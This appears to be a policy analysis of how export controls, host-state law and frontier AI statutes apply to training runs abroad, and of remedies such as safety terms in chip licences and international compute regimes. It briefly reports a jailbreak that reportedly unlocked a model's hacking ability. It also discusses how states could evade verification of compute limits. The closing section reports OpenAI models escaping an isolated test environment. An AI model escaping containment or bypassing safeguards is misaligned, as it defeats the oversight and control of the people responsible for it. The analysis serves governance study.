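Suppose checks in Johor confirm that the 20,000 processors are in their racks, the customer lists are accurate and restricted companies are below their limit. The Paris start-up then rents the whole site for 90 days and trains a model with about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly eight times the estimate for GPT-4 (arithmetic). Nobody has broken an export rule, because export rules govern who receives chips and who uses them. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented its November rule as a way to stop companies evading limits on access to American technology. The rule doesn't require anyone to test the finished model, report an accident during training or stop a run that has become dangerous.

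A government that wants those things needs another source of authority. The exporting state can attach conditions to the chips, the host state controls the territory, and the developer's home state can regulate the company. Sometimes one government fills two of these roles.

### Four arrangements

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | State | Before training | During training | After training |
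|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer in Abu Dhabi | United States (exporter and home) | No approval, and no chip licence for the eight listed companies | California: follow a published safety framework, report serious incidents | California: publish a report on each new model. Commerce can also demand a licence for access |
| | UAE (host) | Terms in permits or contracts, if it chooses | Can inspect or halt the site | Can seize copies, but has no duty to test them |
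| G42 in Abu Dhabi | United States (exporter) | No chip licence until at least 6 April 2027 | Can threaten to withhold more chips | No control on the weights |
| | UAE (host and home) | Whatever it chooses to ask | Can inspect or halt the site | Whatever it chooses to ask |
| Paris start-up in Johor | United States (exporter) | Conditions in the operator's chip licence | Can demand records from the operator | Can refuse the operator more chips |
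| | Malaysia (host) | Operator will have to disclose chip imports (announced in November 2026) | Operator will have to disclose power use (announced in November 2026) | No duty to test the model |
| | France and the EU (home) | No approval | Notice, if a model for the EU market will pass 10²⁵ operations | Tests and incident reports, if the model is on the EU market |
| Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Johor | United States (exporter) | A licence above 12 million TPP | Can order the operator to cut off an unlicensed tenant | Can penalise the operator, but cannot recall the weights |
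| | Malaysia (host) | Same as for the start-up | Same as for the start-up | Same as for the start-up |
| | China (home) | Security review of some data leaving China | Informal pressure on the parent company | Registration before a public launch in China |

Most of these entries are powers rather than duties. The UAE can send inspectors into G42's data centre, but G42 doesn't have to announce a training run, so the inspectors might not know when to come.

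The gap is widest when G42 trains in the UAE. It could use its first 35,000 processors to train a model with 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, then offer that model only to Emirati ministries. No frontier AI law would require G42 to tell anyone, test the model or report an accident. The UAE's promotion in July ended the conditions on G42's earlier chips. Those conditions included limits on Chinese customers, according to Just Security. The November rule restored only a limit of that kind. Humain still needs licences, so the United States could require more of it for a similar training run in Riyadh.

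The Shenzhen company's subsidiary is subject to the most American law, all of which concerns who the customer is. The rule does not make a safety test a condition of the BIS licence. China's rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that the subsidiary trains and sells only abroad.

### Frontier AI laws in the EU, California and New York

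The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. If training will take more than 10²⁵ operations, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing this, which can be well before training ends. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. But the act exempts research and development on models that have not yet reached the market, as well as AI systems used only for military or national security purposes.

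G42 would therefore have to comply if it sold its model in Paris, but not if it sold only in the Gulf. The developer's nationality makes little difference. A French start-up that trained a model in Johor and served only Malaysian customers would probably have no obligations to the Commission for that model, as long as nobody used it in the EU.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has covered developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The definition of a developer doesn't depend on where the chips are, so OpenAI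 would keep these duties if it trained a model at Stargate UAE. But California has little power over a company with no offices or customers in the state, and courts generally presume that a state's laws stop at its border unless the legislature says otherwise.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 applied only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it would not have covered a model that G42 trained and used only in Abu Dhabi.

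Neither the three laws nor federal law requires a developer to ask permission before it starts training. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 set up a way for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary.

### What the host states require

The UAE has no general AI statute. The charter of AI principles it published in 2024 is not binding, and its data-protection laws deal with personal information, not with what a model can do. Saudi Arabia similarly has ethical principles and a data-protection law. Malaysia issued voluntary AI guidelines in 2024 and said the following year that it was preparing a binding law. The most relevant measure is one that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, data centres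 there will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. An official could learn from these disclosures that a site was busy, but not that somebody was training a frontier model there.

Host states can do more. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign law govern some data held in the kingdom. In a "private hub", a foreign government would have its own data centre on Saudi soil under its own law, much like an embassy. In an "extended hub", a company would run the site under a similar arrangement. A "virtual hub" would be an ordinary Saudi data centre where the law of a chosen foreign state applied to a customer's content.

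If the kingdom enacts the draft, a developer's home state could more easily get a court order enforced in Riyadh. But a hub would bring safety duties for training only if the foreign state's law contains them. An American hub would come under American law, and no federal statute sets such duties. A French hub would come under the AI Act, but the Act's reach depends on a link to the European market, so it might not cover a model for Gulf customers. The draft could even reduce oversight if Saudi regulators stepped back from a site over which the foreign state claimed no authority. An official negotiating a hub agreement should therefore write the training duties into the agreement.

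### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 briefly placed American export controls on the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also covered weights produced abroad with advanced chips made using American technology. The text, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, treated the weights as a foreign product and the data centre as the "plant" that made them.

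On this reasoning, a model that Emirati engineers trained in Abu Dhabi could fall under American law because of the chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, G42's 35,000 processors would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days (own calculation). G42 would then have needed authorisation to send the weights to a partner in Riyadh. Mistral's 13,800 processors would need about 84 days, but Mistral could have used an exception for companies from the United States and certain allied countries, provided it didn't send the weights to a country under an arms embargo.

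Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule also set security standards for foreign sites storing controlled weights and limited who could store them there. BIS was evidently trying to prevent theft and transfer of the weights, not to make training safe. G42, for example, could have trained a dangerous model and run it in the same building without moving the weights.

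The 10²⁶ threshold was also a poor measure of a model's ability. Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, though it was trained with an estimated one seventeenth of the threshold compute. The rule would have exempted it anyway, because Moonshot publishes its weights. BIS had a good reason for that exemption, since nobody can control the spread of publicly available weights, but the exemption left the rule covering only part of the frontier.

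According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the rule came with a warning to American cloud companies to watch for possible diversion when they trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and handed over the weights. The warning concerned providers located in the United States, so it did not apply to an operator in Johor.

After BIS said it would not enforce the rule, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take, according to Pillsbury. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the congressional watchdog whether the press release announcing the decision was legally a rule. A year later, Holland & Knight confirms, BIS deleted both the weights control and the provision on weights produced abroad.

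BIS still has some authority over training. Kharon, which sells compliance data, says that under guidance from May 2025, chips or cloud services for training a Chinese company's models may need a licence if the exporter knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This requirement depends on the purpose of the training, so it can apply to a small run. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used such a letter to control two finished models.

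### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the letter arrived. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) describes them as essentially the same model. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, and only selected customers with US approval could use it. Fable 5 was the public version, with extra safeguards against hacking.

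At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own staff. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. It required Anthropic to have a licence for every export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models. Anthropic had no way to block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

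Mayer Brown cites press reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The jailbreak supposedly gave users access to the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. The company said the letter contained no details, officials had provided only verbal evidence, and the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that, according to Anthropic, other public models could also find.

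Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and outsiders can't compare its account with the government's evidence. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its concern. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear technical grounds.

The letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use the second power for a licence requirement covering every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

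The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as a release of controlled technology. BIS had advised the opposite about cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and those opinions were still on its website. It was also unclear whether a model counts as "technology", which export law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter didn't identify that other item. The definition does include the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, long before anyone had this kind of model in mind.

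One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and that Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. A court may therefore never rule on whether the order exceeded the government's authority.

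OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered it first to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The directive is good evidence that the United States can control access to a model without any rule about chips. Customers in Berlin lost Fable 5 as completely as those in Beijing, whether the model ran in a data centre in Virginia or in France. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that allied users had no contractual remedy. The immediate economic damage was probably small, as IO+ argues, because the models were so new that few European firms could have built a business on them. A withdrawal after two years of use would be much more expensive.

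The European Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* describes European researchers as divided over what to do. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", a large joint investment in European models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with models like these, and preferred to secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) reports that on 7 July the Commission published an action plan acknowledging that companies develop frontier AI mainly outside the EU and that its availability often depends on opaque decisions.

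Röttger's proposal suits a host state particularly well. Before granting land and electricity to an American developer, the state can ask for a notice period and guaranteed access for hospitals and other essential users. Although the developer can't promise to disobey its own government, it can agree to keep an older model running and to pay compensation.

**A developer outside American reach.** The letter worked because Anthropic is an American company with an American model. BIS can only require a licence for items under its jurisdiction, and in November it deleted the provision that had extended that jurisdiction to weights trained abroad. If G42 trained a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, a similar letter would probably not cover it, unless the model contained enough American technology to fall under export law. BIS could still threaten to restrict G42's supply of chips. The United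 States therefore has the most control over developers that already cooperate with its testers, and much less over a new developer in a country it has supplied with chips.

### Safety terms in chip licences

Writing safety terms into chip licences is the quickest remedy because it needs no new law. A licence for the Johor operator could require any customer planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations to submit a safety plan to BIS and the Malaysian government before starting. The customer would also agree to tests by CAISI or AISI, the American and British evaluators, before it released the model or moved the weights.

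The operator could enforce much of this using its own billing records. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 28 million GB300-hours, or 58 days of the whole site's work. If officials set the limit at the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.5, a run would reach it in only 1.6 million hours, or a little over three days of the site's work (own calculation). The lower limit would catch more of the capable models but also many ordinary customers, so officials should ask only for a short notice at that level and reserve the tests for larger runs.

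The developer isn't a party to the licence, so the operator has to put the same terms in its rental contracts. BIS would also need a national security or foreign policy reason for those terms. A requirement to test whether a model helps with cyber attacks or biological weapons clearly qualifies, but a general duty to train safely might not.

The larger problem is that the terms would not cover every buyer. They could bind the Malaysian operator and Humain, but not buyers in France, G42 or the eight American companies on the UAE list, because none of these need a licence. BIS's best opportunity to cover G42 is the review due by April 2027, when it could make notice and testing a condition of G42 keeping its approval.

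### Agreement among chip-supplying states

Advanced AI chips depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory. The four governments could agree to supply only host states that regulate frontier training. American law already covers most of the chips, so the agreement would bring few new ones under control. It would mainly make the conditions more durable, because a new American president couldn't drop them as easily. Hosts might also resent the conditions less if they came from several countries.

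The existing forum for such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and decides by consensus, so the suppliers would need a smaller group. They would also have to hold the United States to the terms, which in July 2026 gave the UAE easy access to chips with no conditions on training. China would stay outside the group, but by Epoch AI's estimates Huawei is unlikely to be able to replace large orders before 2029, so for a few years hosts would find it hard to buy chips elsewhere.

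### Belfield's non-proliferation regime

Belfield proposes making the host state responsible. Each country would first adopt its own frontier AI regulation, with risk assessments before large training runs, security standards, reports on how data centres use their chips, and independent tests before release. An International AI Agency would certify these national systems, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear safeguards. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without certification couldn't import the most advanced chips. Belfield would phase this in, starting with joint evaluations by the existing national AI safety institutes and a registry that gives every chip its own number.

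This remedy fits the table best of the four. The UAE would have to regulate G42 to keep its supply of chips, and Malaysia would have to regulate anyone who trained in Johor, regardless of nationality. Nobody would need to decide whether French or American law applied in Johor.

However, Belfield wrote in September 2024, when the United States was among the governments that had made frontier regulation official policy. President Trump revoked the main American order four months later. Without binding federal rules on training, the United States, the largest exporter, might not qualify for certification under its own agreement. The incentive to accept inspections has also weakened, because a country that already gets chips on easy terms gains little by agreeing to them. Belfield expects institutions like these to take years or decades, so they can't help an official with a shipment in 2027.

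### A global compute regime

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a "Pause Button", a worldwide system that would prevent training above a set amount of compute. It would combine limits built into the chips, a global registry to track the chips, and production quotas. An expert panel would lower the threshold as better training methods reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance. The proposal does not assume that governments are ready for these measures.

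It mentions 10²⁵ operations as one possible first ceiling. G42's 35,000 processors could perform that many in just over three days (own calculation), and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than that. The ceiling would therefore stop almost every leading developer, but it would have allowed Kimi K2.5. A pause that also covered models like Kimi K2.5 would need a lower ceiling, which would affect many more companies and be much harder to police.

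*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines whether states could verify such an agreement. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in. It is much harder to prove that known chips are not being used for a large training run, because a state could spread the work over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. One promising method is to limit the connections leaving each group of about 128 chips. The group could still send answers to users, but not the far larger volumes of data that chips exchange during training. Most of the other technical methods need years of development, though inspections and whistleblower protections can partly take their place.

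Scher and Thiergart also point out that export controls make an agreement easier by concentrating compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. Each third country that acquires a frontier-scale cluster adds another government that would have to sign. An official who hopes for a treaty later should count this as a drawback of a very large export now, even to a friendly state.

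### Objections to these remedies

Recipient states can object that the supervision runs in one direction. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai calls BIS's review of foreign data centres "a largely one-way transparency requirement", because applicants have to reveal their tenants, their business model and even the design of their models. The controls target China, where the centre is based, but an Emirati or Malaysian official could fairly say the same. The United States would be asking for safety plans abroad that it doesn't require at home. It could respond by holding American developers to the same terms at foreign sites and sharing the test results with the host. It could also promise not to withdraw models from a compliant ally without notice, which would come close to the negotiated access guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend.

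Other critics doubt that compute is the right thing to control. Al Ramiah and colleagues defend compute limits because they apply before a model exists, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. That is a reasonable argument for using compute to decide which training runs deserve attention, but a weaker one for treating small runs as safe, given what Moonshot achieved with a small run.

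Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how companies contain and use their models. In July 2026, several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the way OpenAI ran the test. Requiring permission to train would not have prevented that incident, and a licence that covers only the training run would miss the same failure in Johor. The licence should therefore also cover the developer's testing and internal use of the model there. It should also require the operator to cut the site's outside connections if a test gets out of control.
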